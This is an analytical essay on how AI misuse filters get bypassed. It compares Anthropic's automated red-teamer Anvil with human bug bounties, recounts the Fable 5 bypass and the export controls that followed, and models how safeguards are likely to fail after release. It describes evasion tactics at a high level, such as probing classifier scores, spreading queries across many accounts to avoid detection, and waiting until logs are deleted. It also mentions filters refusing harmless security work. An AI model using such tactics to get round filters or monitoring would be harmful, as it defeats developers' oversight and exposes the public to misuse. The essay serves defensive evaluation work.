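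Later that year, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues retested twelve published defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*. Most of the defences' designers had reported that hardly any attacks succeeded, but they had in effect tested against attacks that weren't designed to beat their defences. Once attackers could adapt to each defence, more than 90% of attacks succeeded against most of the defences. Nasr and colleagues used both automated methods and a contest with more than 500 participants, and the participants did better. For about a year, that was a good reason to think that an automated red team could not replace a crowd.

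### A machine against the bounty hunters

In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of finding jailbreaks of its chemical and biological weapons filters internally at least as well as all its bounty participants combined. It had "moderate confidence" that it could do this by January 2027. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that Anthropic reached the goal on 6 October. It had built an automated red-teaming system and compared it with the bounties it ran on its biological weapons classifiers between 20 April and 11 September.

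Radar Digital's *Anthropic outperforms humans in 23 of 24 safety tests* (2026) reports that an Anthropic system achieved this result within 48 hours. The fullest account is 智东西's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), a Chinese news report on the technical post that Anthropic published in November. The system, Anvil, runs many copies of Claude in parallel, and each copy studies the responses it gets and decides what to try next. Anthropic gave it the same eight questions as the bounty participants and tested it on three generations of production filters, for a total of 24 combinations. Anvil's best jailbreak produced more severe results than the best human one in 23 combinations and tied with it in the other.

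In one biological bounty, people testing these filters spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks and found a high-severity jailbreak for only one of the eight questions, plus weaker ones for three others. Anvil took one to two days to get answers that would give someone significant help. Its three universal jailbreaks also did better than the two best candidate jailbreaks people had found, on average and in the worst case.

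| Test | People | Hours | Reward | Feedback | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounty on the prototype | 183 active | About 4,720 | Up to $15,000 | Mostly one retry after learning which answers counted | No universal jailbreak |
| Public demo, February 2025 | 339 who passed a level, of 13,960 | About 3,700, of over 10,000 | $55,000 among four participants | Automatic verdict on answers | One universal jailbreak, one borderline |
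| Bounty on the production filter | — | About 1,736 | Up to $35,000 | Sample questions and marking schemes in advance | One high-risk find, none universal |
| UK institute's tests | Its own experts | 10 minutes for one model, 7 hours for a later one | — | — | A universal jailbreak in every system |
| Biological bounty, 2026 | — | 430 | Bounty | — | High-severity jailbreak for 1 of 8 questions |
| Anvil, 2026 | None | 24 to 48 | None | Model's responses, apparently also filter scores | More severe than people in 23 of 24 cases, one tie |

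(A dash marks a missing figure. Anvil's hours are time on the clock, during which many copies were working, so they aren't comparable with hours of human labour.)

The result is strong evidence against the idea that a developer needs a crowd to find the worst weaknesses in a filter, but the crowd still found strategies that Anvil didn't. Anthropic had Claude sort samples of the attempts by people and by Anvil into 54 strategies. Both had used 30 of these, only people had used 18, and only Anvil had used six. A test by Anvil alone would therefore have missed a third of the strategies.

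Those 18 strategies mostly scored low, with a median of 0.38, compared with 0.65 for Anvil's six. Anvil also scored higher on 21 of the 30 shared strategies. This is roughly what one would expect if a varied group of people has more ideas and a machine that can keep working develops each one further. But a low score may only mean that nobody had developed the idea properly, which could be tested by giving the 18 strategies to Anvil. The counts are rough, since they come from samples and depend on how finely Claude divided the strategies.

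The contest also seems to have favoured Anvil. 智东西 mentions that Anthropic's previous automated system lacked tools for probing the classifier's scores, which implies that Anvil has them. It is reasonable for a red team to use such tools, but the result then partly reflects Anvil's better feedback. They help to explain why Anvil completed 118 of 124 cybersecurity tasks while the previous system completed 75 on a similar budget. Researchers could also give Anvil strategies to start from, some of which may have come from earlier human testers. Anthropic chose the measure, ran both sides of the comparison and judged the outcome.

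A bounty draws on a small, organised sample of the public. The 430 hours spent on that one biological bounty are less than a tenth of the time testers spent on the prototype. Anvil has outperformed the bounty participants, but it has not been comparably tested against a population that keeps searching for years.

### What counts as a success

In a cybersecurity test, external experts tried 22 of 24 combinations of task and model and reported success in 11. Anthropic's rules required the guarded model to do all the work. Anthropic counted only two of the successes, because it found that the experts had used a less protected model for part of the work in the other nine. Anvil succeeded in all 24 combinations under the same rules, taking between half an hour and three and a half hours for each.

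The strict rule makes sense for measuring one filter because it isolates what that filter lets through. But a criminal could use a guarded model for the hard part of a task and an unguarded one for the rest, and the attack would work just as well. The experts' 11 successes may therefore be more relevant to estimating harm after release than the two that remained after Anthropic's check.

In another test, Anvil and human experts tried to extract a model's hidden reasoning, the working it does before it answers. Anvil got its first substantial leak after 435 requests, and the experts got theirs after about 102,200, or 235 times as many. A first success depends a lot on luck, but if both sides had the same constant chance of success per request, Anvil would come out that far ahead only about once in 236 contests. By the time Anvil had sent as many requests as the experts needed for one leak,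 it had succeeded on at least half of its 76 target tasks. The worst leaks on the two sides were about equally severe, so Anvil's advantage was in speed and coverage.

The experts spent more than 27 hours before that first leak. If the two figures describe the same search, the experts were sending around one request a second, which nobody can do by hand for long, so they must have automated much of the work. The comparison is then between people who direct their own software and a system that directs itself, and human and automated red-teaming differ less than the usual contrast suggests.

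### Old attempts and new ones

Anthropic also used Anvil to test its updates to the filter against reasoning leaks. When it replayed a fixed set of recorded attempts, the share that got past the filter fell from 31.5% to 0.4%, an almost 80-fold improvement. The improvement was much smaller when Anvil could adapt to the new filter. The number of requests Anvil needed for half of its sessions to succeed roughly tripled, from 2,631 to 9,003 for Claude Opus 5.5 and from 1,254 to 3,764 for Claude Fable 5.1.

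The replayed attempts greatly overstate the improvement against an attacker who can change methods. Most of the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues retested had looked strong for the same reason. In real traffic, the share of successful extractions fell from 18.6% to 8.1% for Claude Opus 5, and from 33.8% to zero for Fable 5.1. Neither laboratory test would have predicted both results. One possible explanation is that a threefold increase in cost has little effect on Anvil, which continues until its budget runs out, but makes many people give up. However, Anthropic made other improvements to its safeguards in the same period and doesn't credit Anvil with the whole decline.

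Other people could build something like Anvil, because most of its ability comes from the model it runs on. 智东西 reports that Anvil generally succeeds more often with a stronger Claude model. When Anthropic left its usual safeguards on for the attacking model, they blocked 97% of the red-teaming sessions, 85% of them at the first request. This protects Anthropic against outsiders who want to use Claude for the search, but it doesn't stop anyone who has a capable model without safeguards. Such a person could make as many attempts in a weekend as a whole bounty does in two months.

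## What happened to AI safeguards after release

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, and three days later the US government effectively forced it off the market because of a bypass. This is the best-documented case of what testers found in an AI safeguard before release and what outsiders found afterwards.

Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Only selected organisations that defend important systems could use Mythos 5, but Fable 5 was available to everyone, so Anthropic added filters for requests involving cyberattacks, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing one. When a filter blocks a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user gets a notice.

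### What the testers found

SC Media's *'Mythos-level' Fable model released to public* gives the results of the main outside tests of the cyberattack filter.

| Testers | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Public bug bounty | About 100,000 attempts, 1,000 hours | Two bypasses, each for one fairly simple task |
| Private bug bounty | 2,000 submissions | No bypass |
| 10a Labs | 20 hours | No bypass (older model behind Fable's filters) |
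| Trajectory Labs | Five days | Exploited a flaw in the Firefox browser (older model, earlier version of the filters) |
| UK AI Security Institute | About two days | Bypass for single questions within hours, later for some multi-step work, but no complete attack |

Including the US government's and Anthropic's own tests, testers spent thousands of hours in total and found no universal jailbreak. The public bounty did find narrow bypasses, at a rate of two per 100,000 attempts. At that rate, 10 million attempts would produce about 200, though many would be repeats. Because the estimate is based on only two bypasses, anything from 24 to about 720 would be plausible. The results were therefore good reason to expect that outsiders would soon find narrow bypasses, and Anthropic warned of this at launch.

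### Three days in June

According to the first public report, Europa Press' *Vulneran la seguridad de Claude Fable 5 en menos de 48 horas* (2026), a security researcher got past Claude Fable 5's filters in less than 48 hours.

*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that researchers at Amazon found a different bypass while stress-testing Fable 5, and that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on a call about another matter, and then to the Treasury secretary. The next day the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the bypass or withdraw the model.

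The Commerce Department then imposed export controls. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic needed a licence before any foreign person, including its own foreign employees in the United States, could use either model. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it took both models offline for everyone that evening.

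Professionals at a company that had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic found this bypass. They weren't selling the method or copying someone else's success, so the episode is closer to another expert test, held after release, than to a profit-seeking crowd's search for weaknesses in YouTube or Google. The crowd had only three days with the model before the model became unavailable, which is too short to show much about what a crowd would find.

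### What came through

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic objected to treating one narrow bypass as grounds for recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It argued that the same standard would stop nearly all releases by every leading developer.

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the Amazon researchers bypassed the model's filter and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic found that many weaker models could identify the same flaws. It tested at least eight models, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, and all of them could write the same demonstration. It concluded that the bypass had exposed nothing unique to Mythos-class models, only routine defensive work that the filter blocked out of caution.

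Katie Moussouris, who founded Luta Security and created Microsoft's first bug bounty, read the Amazon paper at Anthropic's request and came to a similar conclusion. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the flaws were either publicly known or planted by the researchers, and that people still had to do several steps by hand. In her view, the requests were ordinary defensive ones, so the filter had not really failed. Because the researchers already knew about the flaws, their test couldn't show whether the method would also find flaws that nobody knew about, which is the main danger.

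The government saw it differently. David Sacks, who advises the president on technology, said Anthropic had refused to fix the bypass or withdraw the model. He argued that a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon is serious almost by definition, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). A White House official quoted in IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* called the export controls "a last resort". People close to Anthropic denied that it had refused to fix anything and said officials had given it no details at first.

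Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked Mythos's full abilities. This claim contradicts both Anthropic and Moussouris, and the article includes no technical details to support it.

The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* makes the better case for the government. Anthropic itself had decided that Fable 5 was too dangerous to release without safeguards. If people can easily get past those safeguards, the model poses much the same danger as it would without them, and a government could reasonably step in, as it might with other technologies.

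Anthropic judged the bypass by what had already got through the safeguards, and the published evidence clearly supports Anthropic on that question. Sacks and the Center for AI Safety, however, were concerned with what might get through next. The Amazon paper is weak evidence about that because its method reached only mild material. The UK institute's progress towards a broader bypass in about two days was arguably more worrying, and Anthropic had disclosed it at launch.

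The severity of the response is also a poor measure of how bad the bypass was. According to Herrera and Nolan, the National Security Agency had been pressing for export controls before Fable 5 came out, and officials were already unhappy about which foreign organisations had access to Mythos.

### The repair and its price

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with an additional classifier. The classifier blocked the technique from the Amazon report in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says that in the remaining cases the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. It also says that government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong.

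The 99% figure applies to one known technique. An update that blocks nearly all recorded attempts may be much less effective against someone who can change the method, as Anthropic's later tests with Anvil showed for a different filter.

The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that any attempt would make the model worse for defenders. Anthropic blocked the behaviour, so her first prediction was too pessimistic, but the extra false positives support her second.

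### The safety margin

Anthropic expects some bypasses, so it sets its filters to block many requests that are probably harmless. It calls these requests the safety margin.

Suppose a filter scores requests from 0 to 100, and harmful requests score above 70. The operator blocks any that score above 40, so the scores from 40 to 70 are a safety margin. Somebody finds a technique that lowers any request's score by 20 points. A harmless request that scored 50 now scores 30 and gets through. This is a bypass, because the operator meant to block the request, but it does no harm. A harmful request that scored 80 now scores 60 and is still blocked. If the threshold had been 70, it would have gotten through.

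The school in Hardt and colleagues' example set a stricter rule for the same reason. A universal jailbreak has to lower scores much further, in this example by more than 60 points for the worst requests. Anthropic classes the bypasses of Fable 5 reported by the end of June as mild, meaning they got into the margin or slightly beyond it.

The margin protects only against requests that the filter would have scored high without a trick. A harmful request unlike anything in the training data might score 30 even without one. Similarly, most of the phishing pages that confused a commercial filter were unfamiliar to it. The margin also makes a raw count of bypasses misleading, because widening it turns more harmless requests into potential bypasses.

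Anthropic gave Fable 5 a much wider margin than any earlier model. The filters triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, according to the company's early data, but security professionals had much more trouble with them. Valentina Palmiotti, who heads offensive research at IBM's X-Force, complained that Fable 5 rejected even a request to read a blog post.

An answer from Opus 4.8 is much better than a refusal, so each false positive harms the user less, and Anthropic can tolerate more of them. Anthropic can also narrow the filter's safety margin later. At launch, Opus 4.8 answered most questions about biology and chemistry, but Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes an update after which the filter blocks far fewer harmless biology requests.

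### Grading a bypass

Part of the dispute in June was that there was no agreed way to rate how serious a bypass was. Anthropic has since proposed four criteria, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | The output greatly speeds up even experts |
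| Breadth | The technique works on a single flaw | It works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | An attack takes skilled prompting and many retries | The technique works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes specialist knowledge | It is already public |

In the draft that Anthropic published, the scores add up to a level from 0 to 4, and each level is several times as serious as the one below. Reviewers may raise the level, for example if no fix is expected, but they may not lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the level is zero whatever the other scores are.

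By Anthropic's account, the Amazon bypass provided no capability gain, so it would have been a level 0 finding. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this rule, because it had just lost its main product for almost three weeks over such a finding. The rule is still sensible for deciding what to fix first, because a bypass that provides only what other models offer freely adds little danger.

The capability gain from a bypass depends on what else is available. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. A bypass that got a model to find the flaw would have been severe in December 2021, but would score zero today because every scanner detects it. So a competitor who releases a strong model with a weak filter lowers the score of everyone else's bypasses, even though the world has become more dangerous.

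Discoverability can change even faster. The Amazon method was confidential when the researchers reported it, but within days the press had published its outline because of the dispute. This criterion matters a great deal when many actors learn by copying others.

### Image and video generators

Ordinary users have got forbidden material out of image generators in far larger numbers, but often there was little filter to get past. In January 2026 many users of the social network X asked Grok, xAI's chatbot, to alter photographs of real people, mostly women, to show them in bikinis or underwear. Grok posted the results publicly. Most of these users just asked for what they wanted. Others saw that this worked and copied them, so users learned from each other that there was hardly any filter, rather than how to get around one. The episode resembles Elsagate in this respect.

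When OpenAI released its video generator Sora 2 in autumn 2025, it left copyright owners to object if they didn't want their characters used. Copyrighted cartoon characters filled the app at first, and the users who made those videos weren't evading anything. After OpenAI tightened the rules, some users began evading them by looking for requests that would still work.

Finished pictures and videos rarely show whether the filter was lax or missing, or whether someone got past a real one. The YouTube channel that showed only women being shot used Google's video generator, but its clips don't show whether the maker had to disguise the requests. A developer could tell from its own records. If most successful requests plainly state what the user wants, the filter is lax or missing. If plain requests fail and oddly worded ones succeed, and the odd wordings spread from one account to another, people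 are getting past a real filter.

Both cases harm the people in the pictures, but they need different remedies. A developer with a lax filter can improve matters quickly by enforcing its own rules. The history of spam suggests that a developer whose filter is already strict has to keep working on it for as long as people want what it blocks.

### The release pause of November 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay published on 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive argues that whether people can misuse an AI system depends on the developer's safeguards and how it tests them (Amodei, 2026). *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the essay as saying that Anthropic had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" until it could improve its misuse classifiers. Anthropic had found that the classifiers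 fell short of the standard it thinks more capable models need.

The word "recently" implies that Anthropic made the decision a little before the essay appeared. The pause is separate from the delay of at least six weeks in training the next model, although some headlines conflated the two. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) explains that the training delay is meant to give Anthropic time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment (how well it follows people's intentions and values).

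In June Anthropic argued that narrow bypasses were no reason to withdraw Fable 5, and in November it held back newer models because of its filters. These positions are compatible because the harm from a filter that lets through one harmful request in a million depends on what the model can do with that request. A filter that is adequate for one model may therefore be inadequate for the next. Holding back products it could have sold was also a more credible signal than saying its filters are strong. Investors didn't seem to mind, since the shares rose about 7% when the market opened that day.

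### How far AI services resemble content platforms

The evidence from spam, advertising and YouTube applies best to misuse of AI that earns money or produces something to show other people, such as cybercrime or fake pictures, and least well to biological weapons.

Most cybercrime, like a YouTube farm, has to make money. Anthropic expects people who could profit from attacks to try to get past Fable 5's filters, and many of them will presumably stop when trying is no longer profitable. Lower average earnings don't deter someone who wants to build a biological weapon, because that person needs to succeed only once. Etay Maor of the security company Cato Networks told SC Media that safeguards are "speed bumps rather than barricades", which slow attackers down but are unlikely to stop the most determined.

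#### Who can see a success

A video has to be public to earn anything, so competitors can copy it, and viewers and journalists can report it. An AI model's answers are usually private, which slows imitation because other actors don't see what worked unless somebody sells or posts it. The developer may also not hear of a bypass for a long time unless the finder reports it, as Amazon's researchers did. Grok's pictures were an exception because they appeared in public, so imitation and public outcry both came quickly, as they would on a content platform.

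Actors also need to know whether they have succeeded. Fable 5 notifies users when a filter has blocked a request, which is faster and clearer feedback than most uploaders get. If a request gets through, how quickly they can check the answer depends on the subject. An attacker can run code and see within minutes whether it works. Checking instructions for making a chemical or biological weapon takes materials, equipment and perhaps weeks of work. A crowd should therefore learn much faster about cyberattack filters than about biological weapons filters.

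A developer could hide its filter's decisions from users, much as Instagram removed fake follows a day later without telling anyone. Anthropic similarly planned for Fable 5 to silently pass users to a weaker model when they asked for help developing AI models, but the Center for AI Safety reports that the company dropped the plan after a backlash. Honest users want to know which model is answering them, which limits how much an AI service can hide.

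#### Records and repairs

AI developers have an advantage over email providers and search engines because people mostly have to search for a bypass on the developer's own service. Anthropic keeps all traffic on its Mythos-class models for 30 days, including traffic from business customers, partly to detect new bypasses and attacks spread over many requests. Its stated aim is to make universal jailbreaks so slow and costly to find that it can catch people before they use one on a large scale.

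This should work well against a search that takes thousands of attempts from one account. But a person who spread 9,000 queries over 300 accounts would make only 30 from each, and the developer would have to notice that the accounts were connected. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, which suggests that it knew little about who they were. A patient actor could also wait until the records were gone, since Anthropic deletes nearly all of them after 30 days.

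A new classifier protects every user as soon as the developer switches it on, but preparing the one for Fable 5 took up to 18 days, even with government help and the company's full attention. The bypass's exposure time was only about three days because Anthropic had withdrawn the model in the meantime. Withdrawal is the fastest repair, but it also shuts out every honest user, so a developer can hardly use it for every narrow bypass.

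Deferred enforcement also loses most of its value, because a developer who closes an account afterwards can't take back an answer that somebody has already read and saved.

#### Attempts by AI agents

On both kinds of service, AI can now make many of the attempts. In one of Anthropic's internal tests, an automated attacker had 400 turns to get help with a simple offensive task and could rewind the conversation whenever the filter blocked it. It succeeded 5.4% of the time against Fable 5 and 56.6% of the time against Opus 4.8. On more complex and realistic tasks, it hadn't succeeded by the time of release. Uploaders can't rewind this way because a strike stays on the channel.

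Removing human labour could make bypasses much cheaper to find. At launch, Fable 5 cost $10 per million input tokens (pieces of words) and $50 per million output tokens. If each attempt used 2,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, it would have cost 7 cents, and the public bounty's 100,000 attempts would have cost about $7,000 in fees. The bounty's 1,000 hours of work would have cost another $50,000 at $50 an hour. Each of the two narrow bypasses would therefore have cost about $28,500 with human labour and $3,500 without it.

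The second figure is too low because the attacking agent also costs money to run. A narrow bypass for a simple task may also not be worth even $3,500. But most of the cost of searching for a bypass is human time, which agents reduce. A single actor with a good agent can therefore make as many attempts as a crowd, although the agent may miss some strategies, as Anvil did.

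## Estimating before release how a safeguard will hold

Suppose a developer wants to release an image generator with a filter that should block fake endorsements, pictures in which a real person appears to recommend an investment. Scammers want to use such pictures in advertisements. A red team has spent 3,000 hours trying to get one past the filter, without success. The product and its numbers are invented, but a real developer would have to answer the same questions in roughly the same order.

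### The harm and the people who would cause it

The developer should first consider the harm and whether a single success would be serious. One fake endorsement does limited damage, and an advertising network may still reject it, so the relevant measure is how many the generator produces in a month. Suppose the developer will accept at most 10,000. It should set this limit before seeing any test results, because afterwards it will be tempted to choose one that the filter already meets.

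It then has to estimate who will try to get past the safeguard, how skilled they are, what they gain and what feedback they get. The gain mostly determines how many hours people put in, while their skill and feedback determine how much they achieve per hour. Anyone who makes an attempt can see immediately whether a picture appears, so outsiders learn the result about as fast as the red team does.

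An average outsider's hour is still less productive than a red teamer's, so the developer converts outside effort into comparable hours, each as likely to produce a bypass as one hour of the red team's work. To estimate the conversion rate, the developer can have several groups attack an older filter with known weaknesses. If the red team finds a bypass every 40 hours and recruited amateurs find one every 200 hours, an amateur's hour counts as 0.2 comparable hours.

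| Group | People | Hours each per month | Total hours | Exchange rate | Comparable hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curious users | 400,000 | 1 | 400,000 | 0.05 | 20,000 |
| Small-time scammers | 50,000 | 20 | 1,000,000 | 0.2 | 200,000 |
| Specialists who sell bypasses | 500 | 160 | 80,000 | 1 | 80,000 |
| AI agents | — | — | 200,000 | 1 | 200,000 |
| Total | | | 1,680,000 | | 500,000 |

The agents are the hardest group to estimate, because one person with enough money can run a thousand of them at once.

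### From the test to a monthly forecast

If testers spend 3,000 hours without finding a way past a safeguard, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about one success per 1,000 hours. Outsiders who spend 500,000 comparable hours a month could then succeed up to about 500 times.

The red team would have to work about 1.5 million hours without a find to bring the limit below one find a month by testing alone. A hundred testers working 160 hours a month would need almost eight years and, at $50 an hour, would cost $75 million. No developer will do this, and the filter would have changed many times before they finished.

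The limit of 500 also holds only if the testers kept trying new strategies. If they spent half their time on strategies that had already failed, the test counts as only 1,500 hours, and the limit doubles to 1,000 finds a month. The developer should therefore record the strategies as well as the success rate. The Good-Turing estimate, based on strategies that appear only once, then roughly indicates whether the testers are running out of new ones.

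Another check is to split the testers into two teams that don't talk to each other and see how much their strategies overlap. Biologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. Suppose one team tries 60 strategies, the other tries 50, and 20 are on both lists. The second team came up with a third of the first team's strategies, so its 50 are probably about a third of all the strategies there are, which puts the total at about 150. The teams have tried 90 of them, so about 60 are untried.

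The same calculation works on Anthropic's comparison of human testers with its automated system Anvil. People used 48 strategies and Anvil 36, with 30 in common, which gives an estimated total of about 58. Together they used 54, so only about four would be missing. This is probably too optimistic, because the method assumes that every strategy is equally easy to find. Both sides tend to find the obvious strategies, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low.

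The developer can also extrapolate from near misses, as Jones and colleagues did, to get a best estimate alongside the upper limit. If the best estimate is 20 finds a month, the developer should expect about that many but be prepared for the upper limit of 500.

These forecasts treat the 500,000 hours as fixed, but people's effort depends on their results. At 20 finds a month, each find takes 25,000 comparable hours, and most scammers would give up long before that. At 500 finds a month, each takes 1,000 hours, and a seller with a few hundred customers might be able to put in that much time. The forecast therefore probably overstates the number of finds when the filter is strong. Cheap agents weaken this effect because they make it easier to keep trying.

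### Where comparable hours break down

If the exchange rate between amateur and expert hours was measured on an easy filter, it may not apply to a difficult one. Amateurs who need five times as long as experts to get past the old filter may never get past the new one, and their 200,000 of the 500,000 comparable hours should then be counted as zero. Most visitors to Anthropic's public demo, for example, never passed a level. But an outsider may have an idea that the red team would never have had, however long it worked.

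Short and long searches aren't interchangeable either. Nobody passed every level of that demo before the sixth day. If 3,000 people each spend one hour on a filter, they may miss something that one person would find in a month. Outsiders also build on one another's partial successes, which a small red team can't reproduce. The exchange rate for agents will be out of date as soon as a better model comes out, even if the filter hasn't changed.

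NTI (2026), an organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats, also points out that a result applies to one system tested under one procedure. The result can change with the evaluators' access and resources, and even with a minor setting such as how much reasoning effort the model uses, which reports don't always mention. If the red team tested the image generator at one setting and the public gets another, the 3,000 hours of testing may be poor evidence about the product.

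Testers may also not try very hard. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, warn that testers who are employees or shareholders of the developer may not want to get in the way of a release, and that testers get bored. They suggest paying contractors a wage plus a bonus for success, replacing those who do much worse than the others, and making sure none of them owns shares in the developer.

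The estimate of 500,000 comparable hours has so many weak points that it could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. The developer should repeat the calculation with 50,000 and 5 million hours, which give upper limits of 50 and 5,000 finds a month. If the developer would make the same decision in all three cases, the uncertainty doesn't matter much.

### Exposure time and spread

The harm from a find depends on how long the bypass stays open and how many people use it. Suppose each of the 500 finds is a different bypass, and people use each one to make ten fake endorsement pictures a day. They will make 50 pictures with a bypass that stays open for five days, but only five if the developer closes it after half a day.

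Imitation makes the difference larger. If use starts at ten pictures a day and doubles every day, a bypass that stays open for T days produces 10 × (2^T − 1)/ln 2 pictures. That is about 447 pictures in five days and about six in half a day.

| Repair time | Fake endorsements a month, steady use | Fake endorsements a month, use doubles daily |
|---|---|---|
| Five days | 25,000 | 224,000 |
| Half a day | 2,500 | 3,000 |

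Cutting the repair time from five days to half a day reduces total exposure tenfold if use is steady and about 75-fold if use doubles daily. The developer might exceed its limit of 10,000 many times over with five-day repairs, but with half-day repairs it stays within the limit whether use is steady or doubles daily, even with 500 finds a month. To lower the upper bound on finds tenfold, the red team would have to extend its test to 30,000 hours and still find nothing.

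But half a day is an ambitious target. The time runs from the first use of a bypass, so it includes the time the developer takes to notice. The hypothetical developer in the paper by Clymer and colleagues updates its model and filters every 24 hours, and Anthropic took up to 18 days to prepare the new classifier for Fable 5. Before relying on half-day repairs, the developer should practise them. It could have someone use a planted bypass without telling the monitoring staff, and measure how long they take to find and close it.

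### Releasing in stages

The developer can now release the generator, release it in stages or hold it back. If drills show that the developer can reliably close a bypass within half a day, it has a good case for a full release. If it needs five days, it could open the generator to a random 1% of users. Outsiders would then put in about 5,000 comparable hours a month. Even at the upper limit, they would find five bypasses and produce about 2,200 fake endorsements.

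A limited release of this kind also measures how well the safeguard holds. Each month in which no one finds a way past it adds more hours to the 3,000, and outsiders provide these extra hours for free. The table assumes that repairs take five days and that use doubles daily.

| Evidence so far | Hours without a find | Upper limit at full scale, finds a month | Next stage | Fake endorsements a month in that stage, at most |
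|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red team only | 3,000 | 500 | 1% of users | 2,200 |
| Plus a month at 1% | 8,000 | 188 | 10% of users | 8,400 |
| Plus a month at 10% | 58,000 | 26 | Everyone | 11,600 |
| Plus a second month at 10% | 108,000 | 14 | Everyone | 6,200 |

After one month at 10%, a full release could still slightly exceed the limit of 10,000, so the developer should wait another month. In practice, some stage will probably produce finds. Two finds in the first month at 1% would mean two in 8,000 hours, or about 125 a month at full scale, with an upper limit of about 390. The developer would then have to improve the filter or speed up repairs before letting in more users.

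Staged release delays revenue and keeps most honest users waiting. It can also mislead the developer. Specialists who find a bypass early may keep quiet until the full release, when they can sell it to more people. Others may open hundreds of accounts to get into the first 1% of users, who would account for much more than 1% of the effort to bypass the filter. If the developer starts with trusted partners instead of random users, it will learn how often the filter blocks harmless requests but very little about people who want to get past it.

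A staged release can begin inside the company. Johnson quotes Anthropic's chief executive as saying that the company delayed full internal deployment of one frontier model and limited the model's use while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

### What existing guidance asks for

The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, published in February 2025, recommends a similar sequence. Developers state what their safeguards must prevent and whom they must stop, list the safeguards, document the evidence that they work, plan regular reassessments, and decide whether all this is enough. The plan should cover blocking harmful answers, keeping dangerous people from getting access, and maintaining both kinds of safeguard. The institute also recommends that third parties collect or assess the evidence.

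The principles warn that a safeguard can weaken after release as new jailbreaks develop, but the five steps don't include estimating how much effort outsiders will make. In *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, the institute says more explicitly that it expects the number of people trying to evade safeguards to rise after release. That article introduces the paper by Clymer and colleagues, who worked at the institute, Redwood Research, MATS and MIT.

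A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Clymer and colleagues wrote one for a hypothetical AI assistant that could help novices cause large-scale harm. Red teamers try to get answers to a set of harmful requests, and the developer plots how many answers each person gets against the time spent. The developer then uses an "uplift model" to estimate how many would-be wrongdoers would be deterred by the time the safeguards add.

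If someone can make use of Q answers a day and needs r of them, the project takes r/Q days without safeguards. Getting past the safeguards takes another E(r) days. The model assumes that the chance of success stays the same but arrives later:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Here p_pre and p_post are the chances of success without and with safeguards. Suppose a scammer needs 60 fake endorsements and can use three a day, so the project takes 20 days. If evading the filter adds 40 days, the project takes 60. If half of all scammers would persist for 20 days but only 5% for 60, the filter stops 90% of those who would have succeeded without it.

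This measures a filter's value better than the number of hours alone because it accounts for how long people are willing to keep trying. But it works only while each person has to search for their own jailbreak. Once somebody shares a universal jailbreak, E(r) falls to almost zero for everyone. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that many more people can search after release, and that those who share jailbreaks need not intend any harm.

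They deal with this by assuming the safeguards might fail completely. In their simulation, a universal jailbreak suddenly appears, and the risk takes three months to pass the acceptable level, because a novice would need a long time to carry out the harm they have in mind. The developer has promised to improve its safeguards or restrict access within one month, so it can act in time. The argument therefore depends on the harm developing more slowly than the developer responds, rather than on 1.5 million hours of testing.

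The three months come from example settings and rest on the doubtful assumption that a public jailbreak doesn't change how many people try. The history of spam and AI slop suggests that visible success attracts newcomers, so the risk would probably rise faster. Clymer and colleagues describe the uplift model as a toy with highly uncertain parameters. They want testing to continue for as long as the AI model is in use, with testers free to look for jailbreaks on social media and black markets. A small red team can then use the jailbreaks other people find without having to predict them.

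Public rules mostly require developers to make a judgement without specifying how much testing should support it. The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out safety commitments that developers can sign. ALLAI (2025) explains that signatories must decide whether a model's systemic risks are acceptable before they put it on the market, and must reduce the risks if they aren't. The code suggests staged access as one measure. According to the law firm BCLP, signatories must also send the EU's AI Office a report on the model before it goes on the market and later report serious incidents, in some cases within two days.

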